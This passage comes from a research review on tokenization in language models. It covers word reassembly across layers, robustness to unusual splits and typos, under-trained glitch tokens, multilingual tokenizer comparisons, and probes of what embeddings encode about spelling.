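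Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. The number of layers these steps took depended on how the model represents positions. They took one to five layers in models with rotary encoding, which gives attention access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position.

These layers are much earlier than those where Kaplan and colleagues could match artificially split words, starting around layer 8. But matching requires a vector to resemble the word's embedding, whereas copying only requires it to contain enough information for later layers to finish reconstructing the word.

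Researchers also disagree about what the feed-forward network does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving words from an inner lexicon, although a "soft" one that may combine several vectors for one word. Busigin and Pinter scaled the network's output by different factors and found that success rose and fell smoothly, without a threshold. They take this as evidence that the network doesn't look up discrete entries. That conclusion seems too strong, because scaling a retrieved vector would also change the result smoothly.

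### Other splits of the same text

If reassembly worked perfectly, it wouldn't matter how the tokenizer cut a text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested how close models come to this on 20 benchmarks. They left the text alone but replaced the standard segmentation with a random finer one, or with single characters. The models had seen only standard segmentations in training. The table shows how much of their usual score they kept on average:

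| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The percentages slightly overstate how well the models coped, because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. On an easy science test, where most questions have four options, OLMo 2's score fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when it read single characters. It kept 43% of its score, but guessing alone would have kept about 29%. Scores generally fell further with finer splits, and models kept more of their score when they wrote their own answers than when they had to pick an option.

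The ranking follows the models' ordinary accuracy, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to be more robust. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the ranking, but it may still matter within a model family. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same science test on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. It lost 35.8 points when words were split into single characters, while the larger Llama 3.1 had lost 21.5 in Zheng and colleagues' study. The two studies got similar results for Qwen 2.5 (losses of 2.3 and 3.6 points), so the comparison is probably fair, though the Llamas differ in more than size.

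Yang and colleagues also tested whether models reading single characters rebuild the standard tokens inside the network. They counted a token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position in the text. Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, recovered about 96% of the tokens in its best layer, and Qwen 2.5 recovered between 51% and 55%. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed each token's direction from the vectors of its characters starting in the early layers, but fell little when they removed it only in later layers. The models therefore seem to rely on rebuilt words, but a model's recovery score is a poor guide to its robustness. Llama 3.2 recovered more tokens than Qwen 2.5 on all four benchmarks, yet lost several times as many points on each.

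Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed the effect through training. They use "retokenization symmetry" to mean treating all splits of a text alike. They gave OLMo 2 programming problems in many different splits, at successive stages of its training, and compared the vectors at the end of the prompt. During pretraining, when the model learns to predict ordinary text, the average distance from the vector for the standard split shrank in every layer they show except the last, where it grew. The last layer feeds directly into the prediction, so the symmetry is weakest where it affects the output most. Typos produced the same pattern, which suggests that the model was becoming less sensitive to disturbances in general, not just to unusual splits.

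The model improved at solving the problems twice, first early in pretraining and then by more when developers fine-tuned it on instructions and responses. Each time, it improved on both standard and non-standard splits, but it always failed more often on the non-standard ones. Jain and colleagues conclude that robustness to non-standard splits grows with general ability and isn't a separate skill.

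Fine-tuning may matter so much because a model without it tends to imitate the odd spelling of its input. When Zheng and colleagues gave single-character prompts to models that had only been pretrained, the output was barely readable. One model, asked for a recipe, replied that it was "glade tio hear" about the user's guests. The reply was on topic, so the model had understood at least part of the request. Zheng and colleagues think the model treats the characters as misspelled text and continues in the same style. A fine-tuned model has learned to answer in a separate turn, so it doesn't need to imitate the user's spelling. Their experiments with a small Llama model support this explanation, since separating instruction and response into turns was the key factor.

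### Words that stay in pieces

Kaplan and colleagues' test failed to recover 22.6% of split words from any layer. They suggest that these words may be missing from the model's inner lexicon. The test could also fail for other reasons, for example if a vector captures what a word means but not how to write it. Busigin and Pinter's method can't determine which explanation is right, because it needs an unsplit version of each word for comparison. They excluded rare words, technical terms and names that have no token of their own, though reassembly probably matters most for these words.

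Misspellings can be harder for models than splits alone. Llama 2 recovered 93.2% of the words that Kaplan and colleagues had split, but only 66% of those with a typo. A typo changes a letter, which can make the tokenizer break the word into entirely different pieces. But on Jain and colleagues' programming problems, OLMo 2 did better with typos than with re-split text. That may only be because the re-split prompts were altered more heavily, since they contained more tokens than the prompts with typos and so were probably more fragmented.

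A split can also suggest the wrong meaning. If a tokenizer cuts "superbizarre" after the b, the first piece is "superb". *Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2021) found that BERT interprets complex words better when the pieces match the parts the words are derived from, such as "super" and "bizarre".

A sensible-looking split doesn't guarantee that a model will reassemble the word correctly. Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" in two ways. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted almost the same next words as for the unsplit word, such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", which keeps the stem whole, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". This is a single example with no surrounding text, but it shows that the other words a piece usually appears in can distort a model's predictions. Across all the words they split,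 the model's top prediction matched the one for the unsplit word 78% of the time in the best-reassembled fifth and 24% of the time in the worst.

### Tokens that training text hardly contains

Rare words are usually split into tokens that appear often in the training data, but some strings have a token of their own that hardly ever appears there. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, which could make a model behave erratically. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain how such tokens arise and how to find them in *Fishing for Magikarp*.

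Developers often build the vocabulary from a smaller sample of text than the model trains on. If a username or a scrap of computer code appears often in that sample, BPE gives it a token. BPE also keeps the intermediate pieces it creates while building longer tokens, such as "safeguar". In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is left over from " TheNitromeFan".

The developers then train the model on different or more heavily filtered text, in which the string hardly occurs. Training text changes a row of the embedding table only when that row's token appears in the input. The row for an unseen token therefore keeps its random starting values, unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly towards zero at each step.

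On the output side, every training step lowers an unseen token's probability, because the token is never the right answer. The output vectors of all unseen tokens move in a similar direction, and the model learns to give these tokens extremely low scores.

The problem appears only when someone types the string. The tokenizer applies its merge rules as usual and outputs the token, and the model looks up an embedding row that has no learned meaning. The model has no familiar pieces to reassemble, and it can't produce the token if the prompt asks it to repeat the string. Lesci and colleagues measured an advantage for strings in the vocabulary, but that advantage depends on the model seeing the token in training.

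Land and Bartolo used models' embedding tables to find these tokens. They looked for input rows with unusually small values or, where a model uses one table for both input and output, for rows close to those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its vocabulary, one token at a time, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. For OLMo, they also tried all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191, of which 175 were in the most suspicious 2%.

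Several of the models share a tokenizer, which makes it possible to separate the vocabulary from the training text:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX trained its tokenizer and the model on the same text, and the model has very few such tokens. OLMo has nearly the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has many more. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The models differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits Land and Bartolo's explanation that a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's causes the problem. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and in most of them the confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

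### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenizer

Existing models differ in more than their tokenizers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) removed most of these other differences by training 14 models with the same architecture, mixture of training text and number of steps, but different ready-made tokenizers. Each model has about a billion parameters besides its embeddings and was trained on 100 billion tokens: 40 billion of English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Tokens that occur in several vocabularies started with the same random embedding in each.

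The main test consists of 40 simple questions in each of the five languages, such as the capital of France, plus smaller sets on mathematics and science. For each original question, more than 70% of the models gave the right answer. Native speakers then altered the questions in realistic ways, with typos, missing accents, text typed on the wrong keyboard, different word forms or decorative Unicode letters. The measure is the relative drop in accuracy,

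relative drop = (accuracy on original − accuracy on altered) / accuracy on original,

so a model that goes from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25. Averaged over the 14 models, the drops were:

| Alteration | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Word forms (inflections, derivations, contractions) | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Noise (typos, scanning and spacing errors) | 0.15 | 0.21 |
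| Foreign keyboard or romanized text | – | 0.31 |
| Accents and other diacritics | – | 0.44 |
| LaTeX formulas | 0.22 | – |
| Scientific notation and diagrams | 0.28 | – |
| Decorative Unicode characters | 0.53 | – |

Noise such as a misplaced space can disrupt how a tokenizer splits words. The Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" means "day count". If the space moves one letter to the right, giving "güns ayısı", the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 produces gü, ns, ay, ısı, and neither original word stays intact. A model that reads bytes still gets nearly the same sequence as before.

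The tokenizer clearly matters in some cases. The tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, converts decorative letters into plain ones before it splits the text. XGLM's drop on decorative letters was 0.11, compared with 0.51 or more for all the others. However, its tokenizer can't represent such letters at all.

TokenMonster was the most robust tokenizer overall, with an average drop of 0.17, although it has only 32,000 tokens and its developer built it from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps. For instance, unlike many other tokenizers, it treats "hello" the same with or without a leading space. But the model using it also did worse on the original questions. A weaker model gets more of its correct answers by luck, and altering a question doesn't reliably turn a lucky guess into a wrong answer, so part of the apparent robustness could come from guessing.

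Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size or training length does. Their averages give this only modest support. The average drop in performance on altered text was between 0.22 and 0.27 for every tokenizer except TokenMonster. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the drop was 0.26 for models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 0.22 for one with 7 billion, a difference nearly as large as that between most of the tokenizers. The kind of alteration affected the drop much more than either the tokenizer or model size did.

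### Poor splits or too little data?

Noise did more harm in the other languages than in English. Altıntaş and colleagues see a particular risk for languages with complex word forms, where a damaged word can break into meaningless pieces. But their models were trained on less than half as many tokens of each of the other languages as of English, which could explain some of the gap. The alterations could also explain some of it, because native speakers designed them separately for each language.

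Language models tend to do worse on agglutinative languages like Turkish, which build words by adding one suffix after another, than on fusional ones like Italian, where a single ending often carries several meanings. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2025) found no evidence that this gap is explained by how well tokens match word parts such as stems and suffixes. They did find some evidence that tokenization quality in a broader sense plays a role. The gap shrank most when the languages had equal amounts of training data, measured by content rather than bytes.

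The distinction matters because languages need different numbers of bytes to express the same thing. If a language needs twice as many bytes as English, a gigabyte of it contains half as much content, so comparing the two at equal file sizes disadvantages that language even before tokenization.

Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, made this adjustment for 18 languages and then let small models learn their own splits while learning to predict text. The learned splits did not consistently match the meaningful parts of words, as they should have if such splits were always best for prediction. In English, one kind of model soon changed its split of "reaping" from "rea, ping" to "reap, ing". In Tamil, it split one sample word correctly after 450 steps but later switched to a wrong split. Its final splits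 scored from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi, where 1 means perfect agreement with the word parts.

These models had only about 2 million parameters. Vemula and Krishnamurthy also limited tokens to five characters, which ruled out some correct splits. The Hungarian word "brigádokkal", for example, should split into "brigád" and "okkal", but "brigád" has six letters.

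## What a model knows about the letters inside its tokens

When a model joins the pieces of a split word, it gets a vector for the whole word but not the word's letters. Models can still spell many of their tokens correctly. Researchers have looked for the source of this ability first in the embedding table and then in later layers.

The best-known studies of embeddings used models that are now outdated. BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) date from 2018 and 2019, and GPT-J from 2021. Later studies of spelling used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released as late as 2024.

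### Spelling a token from its embedding

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, built a probe called SpellingBee, a small language model that writes one letter at a time. Given only the embedding of "cats", it should write c, a, t, s. They trained it on the frozen embeddings of 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. They repeated this with ten different splits of the vocabulary, and the table shows the average percentage of test tokens that the probe spelled exactly right. AraBERT is a version of BERT for Arabic.

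| Tokens excluded from the probe's training | RoBERTa Large | GPT-2 Medium | AraBERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the test tokens | 31.8 | 32.9 | 40.9 |
| Also the 20 nearest neighbours of each test token | 18.2 | 17.9 | 21.9 |
| Also all words with the same dictionary form | 17.7 | 16.5 | 19.5 |

The probe spelled no tokens correctly when given random vectors instead of embeddings, so the embeddings do contain information about spelling. But the drop between the first two rows shows that much of the score comes from similar tokens. A probe that has learned to spell "dog" can easily spell "dogs" if the two vectors are close. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that typographic variants of a word have similar embeddings in six more recent models, with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. If this was also true of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probe often had a near-copy of the test token in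 its training data. The lower rows are a better measure of what a vector reveals about its own token.

Many of the wrong spellings were partly right. With the strictest filter, the probe spelled "Reed" as "Redd", "break" as "breach" and "Catholic" as "Cravital", though it also spelled "find" as "wive". With the same filter, RoBERTa Large scored 34.8 out of 100 on a measure of overlap between short letter sequences, compared with 7.0 for random vectors.

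Without a filter, the probe spelled most of RoBERTa Large's tokens of two to four letters correctly. With the nearest neighbours removed, it spelled hardly any tokens of six or more letters correctly. It also did better on common tokens, but these tend to be short, and Itzhak and Levy could not separate the effects of frequency and length.

They also tested GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on the words it occurs with. The probe spelled 2.0% of GloVe's words correctly without a filter and 1.6% with one. For whole words in RoBERTa Base, a smaller version of the model, it spelled 43.0% correctly without a filter and 9.9% with the strictest one. Word co-occurrence statistics therefore contain some information about spelling, but much less than a transformer's embeddings do.

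Spelling can influence a vector even when the probe's score is low. CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that reads letters, computes each word's vector directly from its spelling, yet SpellingBee recovered the spelling of only 28.2% of its words, and 12.9% with a filter. Either the vectors had lost some of the spelling or the probe couldn't read the form in which they stored it. A new probe did much better on embeddings that Itzhak and Levy deliberately trained to encode spelling. It spelled 93.5% of unseen tokens correctly.

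### One letter at a time

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, set an easier task, which Sato and Sasano later adopted: deciding whether a token contains a given letter. They trained one classifier for each letter of the alphabet and put all forms of a word into either the training set or the test set, so a classifier couldn't learn "diver" and then recognise "divers". They scored the classifiers with F1, which penalises both missed letters and false alarms. Guessing scores about 50 on this task.

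Kaushal and Mahowald reported headline scores of 93.70 for GPT-J, 86.41 for RoBERTa, 84.25 for GPT-2 and 67.57 for GloVe. Random vectors scored close to 50. The paper presented these as averages over all 26 letters, and later papers cite them as evidence that embeddings contain a good deal of information about spelling.

Sato and Sasano noticed that the headline scores don't match the paper's own chart of scores by letter. According to them, the published values match only those for the letter z. They ran a similar test on three of the models and got lower results, especially after they matched the lengths of the yes and no cases:

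| Model | Headline F1 in Kaushal and Mahowald | Accuracy in Sato and Sasano | Accuracy with matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.70 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 | 84.25 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| BERT (uncased) | 77.48 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

The text of the original paper supports the correction. Kaushal and Mahowald write that the easiest letters for GPT-J were J, Q, W, X and Z, which all scored over 93, and that the hardest were A, E, O and U, which scored between 83 and 86. Even if the classifiers scored 100 on the five easy letters, 86 on the four hard ones and 93 on the other 17, the average would be 93.3, below the published 93.70. So the published figure can't be an average over the alphabet unless some of the other 17 letters also scored above 93. It is plausibly the score for Z, which was among the easiest letters, but this doesn't prove it.

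The main finding holds, though the scores are lower. All three models that Sato and Sasano retested still score well above the 50% expected from guessing, and their order stays the same. BERT's score drops the most, from about 27 points above guessing to 17. Without length matching, Sato and Sasano found 88.0% accuracy for GPT-J, which is within the range of scores that Kaushal and Mahowald give for individual letters, although the two studies used different measures.

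Some of the original paper's other results are harder to assess. For GPT-J, the classifiers found 95.2% of letters in first position and 94.5% in second, and still did better than chance on letters ten or more places into a token. These percentages look high next to F1 scores of 83 to 86 for common vowels. The difference could be because the percentages reflect only missed letters, not false alarms, but they could also contain the same error as the headline scores.

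Kaushal and Mahowald also tested the multilingual model mBART on four scripts. It scored 81.37 for Cyrillic, 80.95 for Latin, 78.61 for Devanagari and 76.37 for Arabic, while the controls scored between 39 and 52. Sato and Sasano did not re-examine these scores. Another reason the scores may be too high is that Kaushal and Mahowald could not keep related word forms out of the training set in this test.

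The effect of token length is better supported. Sato and Sasano trained a small model similar to GPT-2 and tested its tokens in groups by length, again with matched yes and no cases. Accuracy was 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters, 66.7% for those of five, and 62.3% for those of seven or more, a group that contained more than two fifths of the vocabulary. Kaushal and Mahowald also found shorter tokens easier, and suggested that a long token is harder because its vector has to represent more letters.

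They found that the letters of rare tokens were, if anything, slightly easier to detect than those of common ones, while Itzhak and Levy found common tokens easier to spell. These results don't necessarily conflict, because spelling out a whole token depends more on its length.

### From letters to their order

The yes-or-no test ignores letter order, so "stop" and "post" have the same correct answers. Kaushal and Mahowald therefore also gave a classifier the GPT-J embeddings of two tokens and trained it to decide whether one was part of the other, as "ome" is part of "some". It scored 86.56. The score isn't an average over letters, so the mistake about z can't have affected it.

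Random vectors scored 70.03 on the same test, far above 50. Even without any information about spelling, a probe can learn that some short strings, such as "en", occur in many tokens, and then answer yes whenever it receives one of those strings. Only the 16.5-point difference between the two scores is evidence about what GPT-J's embeddings contain.

*Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens* (Hiraoka and Okazaki, 2024) uses a similar test, in which a classifier should detect that "word" contains "ord" but not "old". According to Sato and Sasano's summary, Hiraoka and Okazaki found information about substrings and token length in the models' vectors, but could reconstruct the exact letters of tokens only to a limited extent. This agrees with the SpellingBee results.

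### Spelling in the model's output

Models spell their tokens much better than these probes do. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four models three examples of the form "hello : h e l l o" followed by a new token, and checked whether the models continued with the right letters. They used lowercase tokens that begin a word and have at least five letters, including fragments such as "libert" and "immedi". Every test item was a single token, because if the tokenizer splits a word into "token" and "s", the model can copy the last letter without knowing how to spell the word.

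Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, spelled 94.41% of its tokens perfectly. Amber, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, did worst of the four models, at 58.86%. Each model got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and the fifth letter more than 70%. In earlier trials, models with about 3 billion parameters had spelled too poorly to be useful for the study.

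Hiraoka and Inui then tested whether a token's letters could be identified from its embedding. They trained a separate classifier for each of the first five positions to choose the right letter out of 26. For Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5, accuracy was over 80% for the first letter but fell steadily after that. The further into the token a letter was, the more the model's own spelling outperformed the classifier. For Amber, accuracy was much lower even for the first letter.

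This seems to contradict Kaushal and Mahowald, who found almost no difference between first and second letters. But their classifiers only had to detect whether a token contains a given letter anywhere, while Hiraoka and Inui's had to identify the letter at a given position. An embedding could well contain information about which letters occur in a token without much information about where they are.

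The advantage of the first letter may also be smaller than it looks. Hiraoka and Inui split the tokens at random, so "nation" could be in the training data and "national" in the test data. Related English words usually begin with the same letters and differ at the end. A classifier that recognises related words would therefore do best on the first letter, even if the embedding contained no separate information about that letter. Itzhak and Levy's results with and without filters show how large the effect of similar tokens can be.

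The models may spell better than the classifiers because a later layer stores spellings that the embeddings don't contain. An embedding identifies its token even if it consists of random numbers, so a later layer could use it to look up the spelling, just as a model can learn each country's capital as a separate fact. A classifier given only the embedding couldn't then work out the spelling of a token it wasn't trained on. A model could therefore spell well even if tokens that share letters don't have similar embeddings.

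### Finding the layer where letters become readable

To find out where the rest of the spelling comes from, Hiraoka and Inui trained the same kind of classifier on the vectors after each layer. They took these vectors from the position just before the letter the model had to write. For the third letter of "token", the input ended in "token: t o", and the classifier had to predict k from the vector at the o.

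In most of the models, accuracy rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and then climbed again until it was almost perfect near the end. Hiraoka and Inui calculated how much accuracy improved from each layer to the next, averaged over the second and later letters, and used this to locate a "breakthrough" layer where accuracy rose sharply. In Llama 3, this layer was a little less than halfway through, and in Gemma it came later. Amber's rise was smaller. The breakthrough came at about the same layer when the prompts separated letters with slashes instead of spaces, so it probably doesn't depend on the separator.

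They also measured how strongly each layer attended to the token being spelled. In Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5, this attention was highest at the breakthrough layer. They think accuracy improves there because the model attends better to the right token.

This identifies the layer where a letter becomes readable at the position from which the model writes it, but the model may work out the spelling earlier. The vector at the position of "token" could contain the letters several layers before the breakthrough, and attention could then copy them across at the breakthrough. Probing that position in every layer would help distinguish the two possibilities, but Hiraoka and Inui probed only the position before each letter.

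The classifiers for later letters also had an advantage, because the vectors they read could include information about letters already in the input. After l, i, b, e, r, the letter t is a good guess even without the original token. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the models may also use earlier letters to predict later ones, with their last layers acting more like a language model for characters. This would help explain how Amber can spell most of its tokens although its embeddings reveal so little about their letters.

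Hiraoka and Inui take Amber's low embedding scores to mean that its embeddings contain little or no information about spelling. Amber's small vocabulary left them only 6,130 tokens for training and testing the classifiers, against 19,724 for Llama 3. They reject the small sample as the cause of the low scores because classifiers trained on the same tokens did reasonably well in Amber's middle layers. But vectors from those layers may be easier to learn from than the embeddings. Itzhak and Levy found that SpellingBee improved with more training tokens, so the small sample could still explain part of the result.

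### Testing whether models use this information

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing or removing it and checking whether the output changes. Yang and colleagues did this for whole words. They removed the rebuilt tokens from a model's vectors, and its accuracy fell. There is less evidence of this kind for letters.

Hiraoka and Inui estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3's feed-forward networks contributed to the probability of the correct letter. They then switched off the 100 most influential neurons for each letter position. Switching off the neurons for the first two letters did little damage to spelling, but switching off those for later letters did considerably more.

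The model therefore seems to rely on these neurons when it spells. But Hiraoka and Inui report no comparison with 100 randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage is specific to spelling. The test also doesn't show whether the model uses the letter information in its embeddings, since many of the neurons for later letters are near the end of the network. A more direct test would change the part of an embedding that indicates the first letter, say from t to b, and check whether the model's spelling changed too.

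A model that can spell a token may still struggle with other tasks involving its letters. Hiraoka and Inui describe spelling a token from start to finish as a task that models learn separately, and cite earlier work in which models had trouble naming the letter at a given position.

### Meaningful and meaningless substrings

In *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025) tested models by fine-tuning them to answer questions about spelling, without a separate probe. They used four models from Pythia, a 2023 family of open models that share a tokenizer. The models answered yes or no to questions like "Is sl inside dislike?" The training questions came from only 200 words, enough to teach the format but very little spelling. The test had about 1.2 million questions on other words, with substrings of one to six letters. Marks showed whether a substring had to come at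 the start or the end of the word.

The researchers checked in two ways whether the fine-tuning itself had taught the models to spell. First, they fine-tuned a model with random weights, which did no better than one that always answers yes. Second, they left words beginning with a, h, o or v out of the training questions. Scores on test substrings from the start of such words fell by no more than 4 points. The models must therefore have already had most of their knowledge of spelling before fine-tuning.

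Ciaccio and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer by matching tokens, such as whether "consciously" contains "ously" when the tokenizer splits the word into "consci" and "ously". On the remaining questions, F1 rose from 62 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 83 for the largest (1 billion). The models used the same tokenizer, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the improvement.

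They wanted to know whether models recognise morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, better than other substrings. In "unlikely", the morphemes are the prefix "un", the root "like" and the suffix "ly", while "ike" has no meaning of its own. For the largest model, the F1 scores were:

| Position of the substring | Simple words | Complex words, meaningless substring | Complex words, morpheme |
|---|---|---|---|
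| Start | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Middle | 79 | 76 | 91 |
| End | 87 | 86 | 90 |

Morphemes had a clear advantage in the middle of words, where they are roots, and a small one at the end. At the start, the model did about equally well on morphemes and non-morphemes. The beginnings of words were the easiest part, as first letters were in Hiraoka and Inui's study, except for the smallest model, which did better on word endings.

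The roots' advantage in the middle comes partly from their length. Longer substrings were easier in general, and the roots in the test had at least three letters, while many of the meaningless substrings had only one or two. The gap was 15 points across all lengths, but 13 for four-letter substrings and 8 for six-letter ones.

A better comparison uses the same letters with and without a meaning. For example, "er" is a suffix in "faster" but not in "corner". All four models recognised "er" and "y" better when they were suffixes. Only a few strings occurred often enough in both roles to compare. Among the prefixes, usually only the smallest model recognised the letters better when they were a prefix.

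The way substrings were chosen for the no questions may also have made the task easier. Ciaccio and colleagues picked them at random from the substrings of other words, matched for length and position. If each substring appeared only once in the list they drew from, common strings such as "ly" would occur mostly in yes questions. A model could then score better by answering yes to any common string, as the probe with random vectors did in Kaushal and Mahowald's substring test. This would favour common suffixes in particular, but it can't explain why the same suffix scored better in "faster" than in "corner".

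The advantage for morphemes doesn't mean a model groups related words together in its embedding table. *Kronecker Embeddings* examined the embedding tables of six recent models and found that tokens from the same word family did not form clusters. The first two layers of a small model trained for the paper, with 124 million parameters, did not appear to create such clusters either. Larger models may form them in their early layers, and related words can share information without having similar vectors overall.

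Single letters were the hardest substrings for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. On simple words, it scored 97 on the first letter but only 77 on letters in the middle and 79 on the last letter. When Ciaccio and colleagues grouped words by frequency and tested morphemes, all four models did worst on the most common words, which are usually single tokens, and best on rare words, which the tokenizer splits into several. The researchers suggest that splitting a word may help models recognise its parts. But the rare words were also the ones that were split, so this comparison can't separate the effect of splitting from that of rarity.

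## Where knowledge of spelling comes from

A model that reads subwords receives only index numbers, but it can learn from their order which tokens occur near each other. If tokens that share letters also tend to share neighbours, their embeddings become similar during training, and a probe can use the similarity to guess letters. To find out why such tokens might share neighbours, Sato and Sasano trained the same small model several times, changing the text or the tokenizer to remove possible sources of information.

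The model, nanoGPT, has 12 layers and was trained on about 13 billion tokens of English web text. As in the other tests, the probe's task was to detect single letters, and guessing scores 50%.

Sato and Sasano altered the text in two ways. Substitution gave each vocabulary item a fixed random string as its new spelling, so "she dreams she is dreaming" became "wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans". Scrambling replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, which produced "xwe kmdaws dmj ie dkjsrumez". They also compared BPE with a tokenizer that keeps every word whole. The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent:

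| Tokens | Real text | Substituted words | Scrambled letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 66.7 | 53.8 | 58.2 |
| Whole words | 61.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

A whole-word tokenizer never splits words, so the 61.2% accuracy on real text must come from links between a word's letters and how people use it, or from passages that spell words out. For example, most words ending in "ly" are adverbs, and adverbs have similar neighbouring words. Substitution keeps each sentence's grammar and meaning but breaks these links. The whole-word model receives practically the same sequence of numbers as before, and only the probe's correct answers change, so accuracy falls to 50.0%. On scrambled text there is nothing to learn about whole words, so the probe can only guess.

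With BPE, the model still reaches 58.2% on scrambled text, which contains no real words, grammar or spelling rules, so the only regularity left is how the tokenizer cuts the text. The 53.8% on substituted words must also come from the cuts, since the new spellings are unrelated to meaning. Real text with BPE combines all the sources, but their effects overlap. The 8.2 points from cutting and 11.2 from real words would add up to 19.4, while the score is only 16.7 points above guessing.

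### How a split reveals letters

The earlier string "abcd" becomes "a" and "bcd" if the rule b + c has priority over c + d, but it becomes "ab" and "cd" if c + d has priority.

With the first set of priorities, the tokenizer never produces "ab" followed by "cd" in this word, even if the vocabulary contains both. More generally, if b + c has high priority, tokens ending in b rarely come before tokens starting with c, because the tokenizer usually joins the two letters first. A model can predict the next token better if it learns this pattern, and it can do so by giving all tokens ending in b similar embeddings. This groups the tokens by their last letter, even though the model never receives their letters as input.

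BPE normally learns its merge rules from data, which makes it hard to separate their effect from that of the text. Sato and Sasano built an artificial tokenizer whose vocabulary contains every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a leading space (2 × (26 + 676 + 17,576) = 36,556 tokens). They shuffled the merge rules within each type, such as those that form two-letter tokens. On scrambled text, the probe's accuracy was 62.4%. They then replaced each token with a random one of the same length, keeping leading spaces where they were, and accuracy fell to 50.1%. The replacement removed only the patterns in which tokens appear next to which others, and in scrambled text those patterns come from the merge rules.

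They also counted which letters met at the boundaries between tokens. Pairs whose rule came late in the list met there more often, as the explanation predicts. The probe's accuracy also depended on where in the token a letter was:

| Position of the token | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a word | 49.8 | 54.4 | 90.6 |
| Later in a word | 73.8 | 61.2 | 72.5 |

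The pattern makes sense if letters next to a boundary have the most influence on where the boundary falls. In tokens later in a word, the outer letters were easier to detect than the middle one. At the start of a word, this tokenizer always joins the first letter to the preceding space before applying any other rule. The first letter therefore has no effect on where the boundaries fall, and the probe identified it no better than chance.

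Sato and Sasano don't explain why BPE reveals more about scrambled letters than about substituted words, but token length is a likely reason. Long strings rarely repeat in scrambled text, so BPE fills its vocabulary with short ones. Substituted words repeat as often as real words, so the common ones get long tokens of their own. On real text, the probe did much better on tokens of up to three letters than on those of seven or more, and the same is probably true of these altered texts. BPE also splits almost every longer word in scrambled text, which gives the model more splits to learn from. If this is right, the results on scrambled text overstate how much merge rules reveal about the tokens of ordinary English.

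### Which letters can follow each other

English spelling limits which letters can appear next to each other. Words rarely begin with "ck", for example, and "tch" and "dge" usually follow a short vowel, as in "catch" and "badge". To test whether a model can learn a token's letters from such limits, Sato and Sasano used a tokenizer that cuts words after every three letters, so that "enterprise" becomes ent, erp, ris, e. The tokenizer only counts letters, so the model can't infer which letters a token contains from where the cuts fall.

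The limits can still give tokens with the same letters similar neighbours. This tokenizer would split "request" into req, ues, t and "sequence" into seq, uen, ce. After a piece that ends in q, the next piece almost always begins with u, so "ues" and "uen" both follow pieces that few other tokens follow. The researchers trained one model with this tokenizer and one with BPE, both on real text, and tested tokens of up to three letters:

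| Tokenizer | Start of a word | Later in a word | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three letters | 50.1 | 80.3 | 68.3 |
| BPE | 75.3 | 86.2 | 80.4 |

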